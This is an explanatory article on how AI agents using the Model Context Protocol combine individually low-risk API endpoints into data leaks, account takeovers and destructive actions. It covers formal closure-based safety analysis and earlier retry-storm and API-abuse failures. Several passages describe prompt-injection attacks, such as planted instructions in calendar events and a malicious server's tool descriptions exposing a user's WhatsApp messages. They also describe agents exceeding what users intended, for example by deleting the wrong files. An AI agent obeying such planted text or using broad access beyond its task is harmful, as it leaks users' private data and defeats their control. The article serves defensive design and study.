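# How AI agents turn low-risk API endpoints into large-scale damage, and how to bound it

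## Endpoints, agents and the meaning of blast radius

An application programming interface, or API, is the set of operations that a ticketing system, mail service, cloud host or other software lets programs request over a network. An endpoint is one of those operations, such as "read ticket", "send message" or "delete volume". Security teams usually rate endpoints one at a time, so that reading a ticket counts as low risk and deleting a storage volume as high, and they focus on the high-risk ones. In doing so, they assume that a known program will call each endpoint for a known purpose. AI agents, which are language models that choose and make the calls themselves, weaken that assumption. An agent can combine several low-risk calls into a leak, a deletion or an outage that nobody planned.

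### Tokens, scopes and standing connections

A service usually uses a token to decide whose requests to accept. The token is a credential, a string of characters that the calling program sends with each request. Each token has a scope, the set of operations and data it permits. One token for a ticketing system might permit reading the tickets of a single project, while another permits reading and changing every ticket in the company. When a request arrives, the service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the operation. It cannot check why the program is requesting the data, or what the program did a second earlier at another service.

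Tokens make machine-to-machine integration possible. Suppose a shop wants each new order to appear in its warehouse's system. An administrator approves the connection once and stores a token in the order program's configuration. From then on, the program calls the warehouse's system with no person present, so the administrator's one approval covers every later request. This works tolerably well when the program does only one thing. The token may permit far more, but the program's code never calls the other endpoints, so the extra permissions go unused.

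### Calls written in code and calls chosen at run time

Many large web applications consist of small programs, or microservices, that call one another's endpoints in this way. When a customer pays, a checkout service may call a payment service, then a stock service, then a mailing service. A programmer wrote those calls in that order, so a colleague can read them before release, a test can run them, and a security reviewer can search the source code for every endpoint the checkout service calls. Review does not make such a system safe, but the reviewer has a finite set of calls to examine.

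An agent, which is a language model running in a loop, has no such list. The model receives a text containing the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is an operation the model can call, often a wrapper around one endpoint. The model then produces either an answer or a request to call a tool with specific arguments. A surrounding program makes the call, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit. Each choice therefore depends on everything in the text so far, including results that did not exist when anyone reviewed the system. With 40 tools there are 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible sequences of five calls, before counting the different arguments each call can take. Most of these sequences would be pointless, but no reviewer can read through them all to find the ones that do damage.

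### One session of the Model Context Protocol

Agents reach most of their tools through connectors, and the dominant standard for these is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Before MCP, developers often had to build a separate connector for each pairing of an AI application with a service. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at the AI company Anthropic, which introduced it in November 2024. In December 2025, Anthropic donated it to the Linux Foundation, where the new Agentic AI Foundation now oversees it.

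The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) uses the example of a request for help preparing for a meeting to explain why one request often produces several calls. The assistant may have to check the user's calendar, find recent Slack messages and related emails, and read documents in Google Drive. Suppose the assistant reaches each of these four services through a separate MCP server.

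The session begins when the host, the application that runs the model, connects to the servers. According to the Model Context Protocol project's architecture overview (2026), the host creates one client, a small connecting component, for each server. Some servers run on the user's machine and others on a vendor's. The protocol itself has had no sessions since its revision of 28 July 2026, and every request now carries all the information a server needs to process it. A "session" now means the host's conversation with the user, and risk builds up in that conversation.

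Next, the host requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does and when to use it, and a formal definition of its inputs. The host merges the lists from all four servers into a single registry for the model. The model's context, the text it works from, now holds descriptions that four different parties wrote. A server can also notify the host mid-conversation that its tools have changed, and the host then fetches the new list and updates what the model can call.

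The model now picks a call, perhaps to look up tomorrow's meetings. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's specification, calls tools "model-controlled" because the model can discover and invoke them automatically, based on the context and the user's prompts. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. The protocol leaves the design of the user's part to each application.

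The host intercepts the model's request and routes it to the calendar server, which carries out the operation using its calendar credential. The calendar service receives a valid token and an operation within that token's scope. Such scopes can be broad. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes how users of the MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting site, grant it blanket access to act for them. Its tools may then be able to read and write in all of a user's repositories, private and public. An ordinary integration would leave the excess access unused, but an agent can use any of it.

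Finally, the result returns to the conversation, and the model reads it before choosing the next call. It takes names from the calendar entry to search for in the mail, and the title of a Drive document from an email. Results from all four services end up in one context, along with any failures. The specification recommends that hosts pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and retry, whereas a conventional program stops at an error its programmer did not provide for. Some tools depend on the model to carry information from one call to the next. In the specification's own example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, which the model must pass to a second tool to add an item. These tools are meant to be used in a chain, a sequence in which the result or side effect of one call makes a later call possible or harmful.

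Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out design principles under which the host keeps the full conversation history, and a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects the user's privacy from any one server, but it also means that a mail server asked to send a paragraph cannot detect that the text came from a confidential file in Drive. Only the host has a record of both the file read and the send request, so a check on the combination has to run there or at another point that all the traffic passes through.

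### How widely agents use it, and on which endpoints

In its announcement of the July revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads are a poor count of users because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Tool calls are a more direct measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026 and more than doubled in August alone, though it gives no absolute number. It also reports that Resend, an email service, passed a million calls in a month, and that deployments and logs were among the most common calls at Railway, an application host. Deployments change running systems, so this use goes well beyond looking up information. Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026), a vendor's survey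 of senior technical leaders, found that nearly half of software companies had MCP in production and 19% had it in broad production.

Much of this traffic probably goes to endpoints that already existed. A survey by Zuplo (2026), which sells API and MCP gateways, found that 58% of people who build MCP servers wrap an existing API, while 23% create a new one for the purpose. The sample is small and not random. Zuplo drew it from its own network and the wider MCP community in November and December 2025. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* puts it at nearly 100 respondents, some of whom only use servers, so the 58% may rest on a few dozen answers. Still, wrapping is plausibly more common than building a new API, because it takes little work and tools resemble endpoints. The Model Context Protocol project's guide to servers describes a tool as a single operation with clearly defined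 inputs and outputs, which also describes an endpoint fairly well. Whoever rated the risk of an existing endpoint will usually have assumed that a conventional program would call it.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The shared context exposes an agent to prompt injection, a weakness that conventional programs lack. Prompt injection is text in data the model reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results all reach the model as text. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers write, in a March 2026 post on how servers describe their tools, that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones that an attacker embedded in a web page, an email or a calendar event. In the meeting example, anybody who can send the user an invitation can write into the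 model's context. The maintainers cite such a demonstration, in which researchers combined a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine.

Attackers can also use tool descriptions to manipulate an agent. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server was connected to the same client as a trusted WhatsApp server. The malicious server's tool descriptions made the client expose the user's messages, even though the trusted server only answered valid requests.

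An attacker of this kind gets the agent to send requests with its own token, so every endpoint along the way receives a request that it should accept. Security engineers have long called a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that is led to use its own authority for someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its home directory so that it could record statistics. A user told the compiler to put its debugging output into a file in that directory that held the company's billing records. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, so the compiler overwrote the file and the billing information was lost.

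Hardy then asked when the compiler had become faulty, since its code for writing debugging output had originally been correct. He concluded that the fault arose when Tymshare added the permission. The compiler then had two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own permission to write in the directory, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Hardy also rejected the obvious repair, checking for the name of the billing file, because the directory held other sensitive files and might hold more later. Somebody who connects a fifth server to an agent that has worked well with four is doing roughly what Tymshare did. The agent's code stays the same and each server may be sound, but the added authority can make previously harmless behaviour harmful. An agent is arguably in a worse position than the compiler, because anybody whose text reaches its context may be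 able to direct it.

### Blast radius

Blast radius is the most damage that one failure can do before somebody or something stops it. The term is vague until one specifies the damage, and three measures are enough to specify most of it.

Reach is the set of systems the failure can affect. The agent's token scopes set a first limit, but chained actions can extend the damage beyond it. For example, an agent whose token only permits reading support tickets can still reach a database if a ticket contains the database password and the agent has a tool that can connect to databases.

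Volume is the number of records or actions affected before the agent is stopped. If an agent makes r calls a second, each call touches n records and the agent runs for t seconds, the volume is r × n × t. At two calls a second and 50 records a call, an agent that runs for ten minutes touches 60,000 records. A person who makes one such call every ten seconds would touch 3,000 in the same time. Some endpoints accept a whole table in one call, and for those n is so large that any alarm comes too late to limit the damage.

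Reversibility is how fully the result can be undone, and with how much effort. Read operations tend to get the mildest risk ratings because they change nothing in the system being read, but a disclosure that starts with a read can be the least reversible harm. If an agent deletes 10,000 records, restoring them may take an hour's work, provided there is a recent backup that the agent could not also delete. If it emails just one patient's record to a stranger, no backup can undo the disclosure.

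A rating for a single endpoint captures little of this. MCP lets a server attach four optional hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. A host is supposed to assume the worst when a hint is missing and to distrust hints from servers it has no reason to trust. The maintainers acknowledge that even accurate hints don't fully describe the risk. They give the example of `search_emails`, which they call neither safe nor dangerous in isolation because the risk depends on the agent's other tools. An agent with only that tool can mislead its user with a bad summary. An agent that can also post to a public page can leak what the search finds, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The maintainers therefore describe the risk profile as "a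 property of the session, not of any single server", since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

An endpoint's risk rating also depends on who calls it, even when the token and its scope stay the same. A nightly archiving program sends `search_emails` a fixed query that a programmer chose, while an agent writes its query from text it may have just read in a stranger's message. Ratings can also become outdated when a tool's use changes. The NSA gives the example of a trivial server that provides weather information for a location, which a developer might deploy without restrictions and later repurpose to handle sensitive data about the users or assets there. It concludes that risks such as agents calling new tools at run time are not isolated problems that developers can patch at the endpoint level.

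None of this requires an attacker. An agent can take an identifier from the wrong search result and delete the wrong volume with a valid call. A request can also be ambiguous. In an example from the MCP maintainers, a user asks an agent to "clean up old files", and an agent with a `delete_file` tool has to decide what counts as old unless the host asks the user first. The NSA notes that two AI travel agents may interpret the same prompt differently, one linking it to an earlier email about holiday plans and the other treating it as a new query. A filter for planted instructions doesn't help in these cases, but a narrower token limits the damage whatever the cause.

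## Formal results on why safe parts can make an unsafe system

The MCP maintainers' remark that risk belongs to the session rather than to any one server can be stated precisely in mathematics. If some outcomes require several capabilities at once, checking each capability separately cannot establish that the combination is safe. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with a three-element example and gives a fast procedure for checking any given combination. The proof is correct and short enough to follow by hand, but its usefulness to an architect depends mostly on what the underlying model leaves out.

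### Capabilities, rules and closure

A capability in Spera's model is anything the system can do or has obtained, such as reading a mailbox or controlling an account. Spera writes each composition rule as a pair (S, T), meaning that a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T. A collection of these rules is called a directed hypergraph, a graph in which each arrow can start from several points instead of just one.

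The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can reach from A. Formally, it is the smallest set C that contains A and that, for every rule (S, T), contains all of T whenever it contains all of S. To compute it, start with A and repeatedly add whatever the satisfied rules produce:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with T, for every rule (S, T) whose S lies entirely in Cᵢ

The computation stops when a round adds nothing new. Every earlier round adds at least one capability, so a system with n capabilities needs at most n rounds.

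Spera's faster version avoids rechecking every rule in every round by giving each rule a counter of the required capabilities still missing. When a capability becomes available, the program lowers the counter of each rule that requires it, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules that require at most k capabilities each, the program lowers counters at most mk times, because each capability becomes available only once. The running time is therefore O(n + mk), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to n + mk. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with up to four requirements each, that is about 21,000 elementary steps, which take an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second.

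Finally, the forbidden set F contains the outcomes that the designer wants to rule out. A starting set is safe if its closure contains nothing from F.

### A bulk export from three low-risk endpoints

Suppose a company's assistant has three endpoints, and a reviewer has rated each of them low. "Read mailbox" changes nothing. "Request password reset" only makes a service email a link to the account's registered address, which anybody can do from the login page. "Export report" only returns data that the logged-in account may already see. Suppose also that the mailbox belongs to an administrator of the customer database, and that the database service accepts the emailed link as sufficient proof of identity. Two rules then hold:

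- read mailbox + request password reset → control of the administrator's account
- control of the administrator's account + export report → bulk export of customer records

The company forbids only the bulk export. Starting from the three endpoints, the closure grows as follows.

| Round | Rule that fires | Capabilities after the round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | read mailbox, request password reset, export report |
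| 1 | mailbox + reset | the same three, and control of the account |
| 2 | account + export | the same four, and bulk export |
| 3 | none that adds anything | no change, so the computation stops |

The export rule cannot fire in round 1 because the assistant does not control the account yet. It fires in round 2 because the reset rule has given the assistant that control. The closure now contains a forbidden outcome, so the starting set is unsafe.

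Every pair of these endpoints is safe, so a reviewer who checked all three pairs would have approved them. The mailbox and the reset together give control of the account, but they give nothing more without the export endpoint. The other two pairs satisfy no rule. If the company had also forbidden control of the account, the mailbox and reset pair would have failed, so the verdict depends on the forbidden list as well as the rules.

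In this model, the company can repair the system either by removing one of the three endpoints or by changing a rule. For example, the database service could require a code from the administrator's phone as well as the link. This adds a third requirement to the reset rule, which the assistant cannot meet. Adding a capability never makes an unsafe agent safe, because adding to the starting set never shrinks its closure. For the same reason, removing an endpoint never makes a safe agent unsafe, which is a simple formal argument for narrow permissions, at least within the model.

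### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

Spera's central theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is unsafe. The proof uses three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, of which only f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. The rule requires both u₁ and u₂, so the closures of {u₁} and {u₂} add nothing to either set, and both sets are safe. The closure of {u₁, u₂} also contains f, so the union is unsafe. The two sets may belong to two agents that start to cooperate, or to two connectors that a user adds to one agent.

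A graph of pairwise links cannot reproduce this failure, because an arrow in such a graph means that its starting point alone is enough to reach its end. Every route therefore begins at a single point in A or B, and the set containing that point can reach the end of the route without the other set. So cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), and combining two safe sets never makes anything forbidden reachable.

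A security team that maps attack paths as arrows between pairs of capabilities therefore can't represent this takeover correctly. If it draws an arrow from "read mailbox" to "control of the account", it flags every assistant that reads mail as dangerous, but if it leaves the arrow out, it misses the takeover. Spera acknowledges that the team could add a point for "mailbox and reset together". However, plain arrows can't express the rule that this point becomes available only when both capabilities are present.

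*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that a single list of approved agents cannot always allow every safe pair and rule out every dangerous one. Its example uses senders and receivers, each with a number. A sender only transmits its number. A receiver does nothing unless it gets its own number, in which case it runs a dangerous program. Each agent is safe alone, and a sender and receiver are dangerous together only if their numbers match. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so a list that allows every safe pair must include all four. But that list also allows sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair. A stricter list can avoid this by leaving some agents out, but it then rejects some safe pairs. Most companies' lists of approved connectors probably face the same choice between allowing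 dangerous pairs and rejecting safe ones.

### Three preconditions and the growth of review

The leak condition fits the model as a single rule. Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, names its three parts as access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and the ability to exfiltrate information. In Spera's notation this becomes:

- untrusted input + private data + a way to send data out → leak

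Here "leak" means a leak is possible, since an attacker still has to plant the text and the model still has to follow it. The rule fires only when all three parts are present, so checking them in pairs would again find nothing.

One endpoint can supply more than one of the condition's three parts. "Read mailbox" supplies two, because the messages are private and strangers can write them. An agent that also has "send message" meets the whole condition with two endpoints. A single server can also be enough. Willison had worried mainly about users combining several MCP servers, one for each part, and then found that GitHub's official server supplied all three. Counting servers is therefore a poor way to judge whether an agent meets the condition.

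Human review scales badly for rules of this kind. Forty endpoints form 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need 65 hours for the pairs and about 823 hours for the triples. A 41st endpoint adds 40 pairs and 780 triples. These counts exclude different call orders, repeated calls and larger sets, such as the 658,008 possible sets of five.

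The closure makes most of this enumeration unnecessary. If the closure of all 40 endpoints contains nothing forbidden, every smaller selection is safe too, so computing it once covers about 1.1 trillion possible selections. If the full set is unsafe, as it probably will be for a company with mail, files and a customer database, somebody has to decide which selections to allow.

### What is cheap to compute and what is hard

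Checking one selection takes little computation because it requires only one closure. A host could run this check whenever a user connects a server or a server changes its list of tools. To find out in advance which single additions would complete a forbidden chain, the host could add each absent endpoint in turn and recompute the closure.

A company might prefer to list the forbidden combinations themselves. The useful entries are the minimal unsafe sets, which become safe if any one member is removed. The mailbox, the reset and the export form one such set. Spera claims that deciding whether a given set is minimal is coNP-complete, which would put it in a class of problems with no known fast general method. But the test is easy under the paper's own definition. For a set of b capabilities, it takes one closure to check whether the whole set is unsafe, and b more to check whether it becomes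 safe when each member is left out. The password example has three members, so it needs four closures.

Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is hard because there can be so many. Suppose a forbidden outcome requires 20 intermediate results, and each result has its own pair of endpoints that can supply it, for 40 endpoints in total. Any choice of one endpoint from each pair is then a minimal unsafe set, so only 41 rules produce 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, of them. Finding the smallest unsafe set is also hard in general, since rules of this shape can encode the hitting-set problem, which has no known fast solution. Real collections of endpoints may well be easier to analyze, as few harmful chains need 20 separate intermediate results.

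Another of Spera's claims, that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, fails on the paper's own example. Spera uses this claim to derive a guarantee for choosing capabilities one at a time. In the three-capability system, adding either u₁ or u₂ to an empty set enlarges the closure by one, but adding u₂ after u₁ enlarges it by two, because it also adds f. Returns can therefore increase, which is worse for security, since a connector may add far more reach as the tenth than it would have as the first. Neither mistake affects the central theorem or the closure algorithm.

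Predicting whether a particular agent will make the harmful calls is much harder than computing a closure. Franco and Gershenson prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent with unlimited memory and running time will ever request a dangerous program. If the context, the values in it and the running time are all limited, an algorithm can decide the question, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe means it has no fast general solution. This hardness result holds even for a verifier that can read the agent's full description. These are worst-case results about agents constructed to be hard to check, so they don't establish how hard a typical agent is to check.

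The closure avoids this difficulty by ignoring the model's choices and assuming that the agent might make any combination of the calls available to it. It therefore flags even assistants that would never reset a password. But if the rules are complete, a verdict of "safe" holds whatever the model decides and whatever an attacker gets it to do. This guarantee is perhaps the best practical argument for the approach, though completeness is a demanding condition.

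### What the equivalence with Datalog adds

In a companion paper, Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a rule language that database researchers have studied for decades. Each capability becomes a fact and each composition rule becomes an if-then rule. The first rule of the password example turns into:

- has(read mailbox) and has(request password reset) ⇒ has(account control)

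From the starting facts, the Datalog program derives exactly the members of the closure. The translation also works in reverse, so any program in this variable-free form describes a system of capabilities. In Datalog, the theorem about unsafe unions describes one rule with two conditions, neither of which derives the conclusion alone.

Existing Datalog methods can then handle some of the computation. When somebody adds or removes a rule, a method called delete and re-derive revises only the conclusions that depend on that rule. The savings are modest for a single closure, which takes little computation anyway. They are larger for the audit map that Spera proposes, which covers what an agent can already reach and what it could safely acquire next, because building that map from scratch takes roughly one closure for every capability in the system.

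Datalog also has a standard way to record why a conclusion holds. For the bulk export, the record would list the three starting endpoints and the two rules that fired, and an auditor could replay them in order. This may be the most useful idea to borrow from Datalog, because an administrator given only a verdict of "unsafe" would have to guess which of 40 endpoints to remove.

Spera presents the equivalence as the first way to decide in polynomial time whether one agent's audit map is contained in another's. That seems to overstate the gain, since one could already compute both maps in polynomial time and compare them. The equivalence is more useful for showing the model's limits. In this form of Datalog, adding facts never removes a conclusion, so the model cannot represent a revoked capability or a condition that depends on an exact count.

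### Joint preconditions in benchmark tasks

The theorem would matter little if real tasks rarely had joint preconditions. Spera looked for them in 900 recorded sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench, and found at least one in 383 of them (42.6%). The share was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. TaskBench includes explicit graphs of the dependencies between tools. For ToolBench, Spera inferred the dependencies with an automated rule. To check the rule, two people labelled a sample of 50 sequences by hand, with substantial agreement between them. The same team processed both datasets with the same method, and the paper lists results for two more benchmarks as pending.

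The 42.6% figure supports the claim that a map of pairwise links would misdescribe a large share of ordinary tool use. It does not measure danger, because joint preconditions in these data are a normal part of useful work. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, the assistant can issue an itinerary only after it has booked both a flight and a hotel, which is harmless. Estimating danger would require defining forbidden outcomes and counting how often permitted tools reach them, which this study did not attempt. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which measured risky combinations in a public registry, calls the theorem a "structural existence proof" that does not predict how often the failure occurs.

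The two papers are also inconsistent about two figures. The earlier paper attributes the 42.6% to the public benchmarks, but Spera's Datalog paper gives the same number, with the same confidence interval, as the share of sessions in a telecommunications deployment with 12 capabilities. The Datalog paper also treats 38.2% as cases in which two safe sets combined to reach something forbidden. In the earlier paper, that figure is the rate at which a simple planner started a step before all of its inputs were ready, which is a scheduling error. Until the author resolves these differences, the percentages deserve less weight than the proof, which readers can check.

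### An old result in a new setting

As Wang and colleagues note, McCullough showed that a property called non-interference can fail when the outputs of one system become inputs of another, even if each system has the property on its own. Non-interference means that secret inputs have no effect on what an observer without clearance can see. McCullough's theorem, which came decades before Spera's, is about information flow rather than reachable capabilities, but its implication for engineers is much the same, that certifying each component does not certify the system built from them.

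Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians already knew that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have long studied how attackers combine minor privileges into major ones. Spera claims to state the failure precisely for systems of agents and to supply tools for checking them. Spera works at a company, Minerva CQ, and the paper discloses a provisional patent on the method it describes, so Spera has a commercial interest in architects adopting closure checks. That is a reason to want independent tests of the claims about practical value, though it doesn't affect whether a three-element proof is correct. Spera names a production trial as the most important next step but leaves it to future work.

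### What a closure leaves out

A closure is only as accurate as its list of rules, which somebody has to write beforehand. No API document contains the rule that access to a mailbox and a password reset together give control of an account. The two endpoints may come from different vendors, and whether the rule holds depends on how a third party verifies identity. If the rule is missing, the algorithm returns "safe" without indicating that anything is missing. Rules can also depend on data, as when a support ticket contains a database password. Spera suggests learning rules from records of past tool use, but leaves open how many records this would take. Ordinary records would also contain few harmful combinations, and none that nobody has tried yet.

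The model also assumes that a system never loses a capability once it has derived it. This makes the closure fast to compute, but it means the model doesn't represent when actions happen. An agent that archives a folder before deleting the original keeps the contents, which it would lose if it deleted the folder first. Both sequences have the same closure because they use the same two endpoints. The model doesn't represent quantity either, so an agent that reads one customer record has the same capability as one that reads a million.

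Losing the last copy of a file combines these problems. Deleting either the file or its backup does little harm while the other exists. A designer could write a rule that the two deletion endpoints together give permanent loss, but it would flag every agent that holds both, including one that safely tidies old files and old backups every night. The closure can forbid the combination, but it cannot identify which deletion removes the last copy. Petri nets, an older formalism in which a step can use up what it requires, can represent such changes, though checking which states they can reach takes far more computation in general.

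Harm can also build up through disclosures that are acceptable one at a time. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) includes this case in its formal account of why approving each action separately does not amount to approving the whole. For example, a user may consent to an assistant sharing a limited amount of calendar information. Each message stays within the per-message limit, but the total exceeds what the user agreed to. A monitor can catch this by keeping a running total of what the assistant has disclosed, but a set of capabilities contains no such total.

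The same paper describes a violation that no single run reveals. A scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but may not let the reasons for busy slots affect what it tells them. In one run, a busy slot holds an ordinary meeting and the assistant proposes slot 10. In another, the same slot holds a confidential interview and the assistant proposes slot 11. Both proposed slots are free in both runs, so each message is acceptable on its own. Only comparing the runs shows that the proposal changed with the hidden reason. The two runs use the same endpoints and rules, so their closures are identical.

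Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. The policy requires runs with the same authorised information to produce the same disclosures. A single run always complies because it can only be compared with itself, so flagging it for violating this policy would be a false alarm. A monitor could block every message the assistant sends after reading the private reasons, but that would also stop many harmless ones. Comparing runs works better. However, a language model may choose between two free slots at random, so one difference between two runs can be chance, and a monitor needs many runs before it can treat the pattern as evidence of a leak.

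## What microservices, mobile apps and shared tokens showed before agents

A closure leaves out quantity and timing, and both have caused serious failures in conventional systems. Long before agents, engineers had documented how ordinary requests overload a service, how valid calls do harm in large numbers, how apps pool their permissions, and how one stolen set of tokens gives access to many companies' data.

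### Retries that multiply through layers

Calls between services often fail for temporary reasons, such as a dropped connection, so programmers usually make the caller retry. The Amazon Web Services guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* calls retries "selfish" because the caller uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of an answer. Retries do little harm while failures are rare, but when several layers of services each retry, the number of calls multiplies.

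Suppose a shop's gateway calls a checkout service, which calls a stock service, which calls a storage service, which queries a database. Each of the four callers makes up to three attempts. If the database stops answering, the storage service sends three queries and reports a failure. The stock service then calls it twice more, which brings the total to nine queries. With three attempts each, the checkout service raises the total to 27 and the gateway raises it to 81, so one click by a shopper multiplies the load on a database that was already in trouble. AWS gives the same calculation for five layers, where the load rises 243-fold. In general, k layers that each make up to a attempts can produce up to aᵏ calls at the bottom.

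The multiplication is almost invisible on an ordinary day. If each query fails independently with probability p, the four layers together keep trying until one query succeeds or all 81 are used up. The expected number of queries per click is then

1 + p + p² + … + p⁸⁰ = (1 − p⁸¹) / (1 − p)

This comes to 1.01 when 1% of queries fail, 2 when half fail, about 10 when 90% fail, and 81 when all of them do. With retries at one layer only, it could never exceed three. Real overloads are worse than the formula suggests because failures aren't independent, and every extra query makes the next failure more likely. Brooker (2021) points out that engineers will see the daily error rate fall as they add retries, although the same change can turn a small outage into a surge of retries. AWS's guidance, *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls*, therefore recommends retrying at only one level, with a maximum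 number of attempts and growing, randomized waits between them.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

An overload of this kind can continue after the original fault is gone, which engineers call a metastable failure. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600, so some requests time out and their callers retry, until the load reaches 1,400. When the interference stops, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400, so requests keep timing out and callers keep retrying. In a simulation in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), the queue was still full 600 seconds after the load had gone down.

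Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and in more than 55% engineers had to shed load directly to recover. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. The sample includes only failures serious enough for a public report, and the team had to interpret vague reports, so these figures show that the pattern recurs in severe outages but not how common it is overall. The team attributes these failures to ordinary efficiency measures rather than a particular bug. For example, a database that handles 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache answers 90% of them, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle.

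An outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database service in September 2015 began with read-only requests. Each storage server regularly requests a list of the table parts it holds from an internal service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a newly popular feature had made some of these lists so long that replies took almost the full time limit. At 2:19 a.m., a brief network fault made many servers request their lists at once. Replies exceeded the limit, and the servers that didn't receive their lists in time stopped accepting customers' requests and tried again. Healthy servers then began to fail their routine checks too. By 2:37 a.m. the error rate was far above any level of the previous three years, and it settled at about 55%.

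Engineers tried to add capacity, but the overloaded service could not process their administrative commands. At 5:06 a.m. they paused requests to the service, which reduced retries enough for them to add servers. Error rates returned to tolerable levels at 7:10 a.m., almost five hours after the brief fault that started the trouble. Amazon's queueing, monitoring and automatic scaling services all kept data in DynamoDB, so they failed too, and automatic scaling did not clear its backlog until 10:52 a.m.

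Ten years later the same service failed through a combination of routine steps. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program that writes plans for the service's network addresses and three copies of a second program that apply them. On 19 October 2025 one copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but that was no longer true when it acted, and it overwrote a newer plan. Another copy, which had just finished applying its own plan, was deleting old plans as it was supposed to, and it deleted the one the slow copy had just applied. This removed all the addresses for the service's regional endpoint. Engineers restored them after about two and a half hours, but the system that manages Amazon's physical servers then had so many connections to renew that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. New virtual machines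 did not launch normally until 1:50 p.m., more than 11 hours after the repair.

### Valid calls in harmful numbers

Repeated requests can also do harm even when every server has capacity to spare. The 2023 edition of the API Security Top 10, a list of risk categories from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), covers three versions of this problem. The list does not count incidents.

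The first entry, broken object level authorization, makes enumeration possible. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* explains that a server may use an identifier in the request to choose which record to return, without properly checking whether the caller may see it. A customer who changes invoice number 1001 to 1002 sees one stranger's invoice, but the same missing check lets a program that counts upward at ten calls a second collect 100,000 invoices in under three hours.

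Limiting the size of each response does little on its own to stop a caller from reading a large dataset. Rapid7's *OWASP Top 10 API Security Risks 2023* (2023) recommends, under the entry on resource consumption, that developers restrict the number of records in each reply. With a limit of 100, a caller who is entitled to read a million customer records needs 10,000 calls to read them all. At two calls a second, that takes about 83 minutes, unless another control also limits the call rate or the total.

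Aggregation combines replies from different endpoints, rather than many replies from one. Suppose one endpoint confirms whether an email address has an account, another returns the account's public profile, and a third lists the events that the account's owner plans to attend. Each reply is fairly harmless on its own. But a program that starts from a list of addresses and joins the three replies can show where thousands of named people plan to be next week. Every request would pass its endpoint's access check, because each endpoint returns only what its designers intended.

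OWASP's sixth entry concerns business functions that work as intended. A10 Networks' *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* describes the weakness as exposing a legitimate function, such as buying a product or posting a comment, without allowing for the harm it could do if automated at scale. Wallarm's *Unrestricted Access to Sensitive Business Flows* lists results such as fake accounts, spam and the bulk purchase of goods for resale. In Security Boulevard's *OWASP Updates Top 10 API Security Risks* (2023), a customer buys every seat on a flight and cancels at the last minute without charge, leaving the airline little time to resell the seats.

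A general-purpose scanner can hardly rate such an endpoint, because the harm depends on the business. A10 Networks notes that the same behaviour may be acceptable in one industry and a serious risk in another. OWASP's *API6:2023 機密性の高いビジネスフローへの制限のないアクセス* (2023, Japanese edition) rates the weakness as widespread and easy to exploit. It also describes how attackers prepare by manually working out which endpoints a business process uses and how they fit together. This work has been a modest obstacle to attackers, but agents do the same kind of work on every task.

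### Apps that pool their permissions

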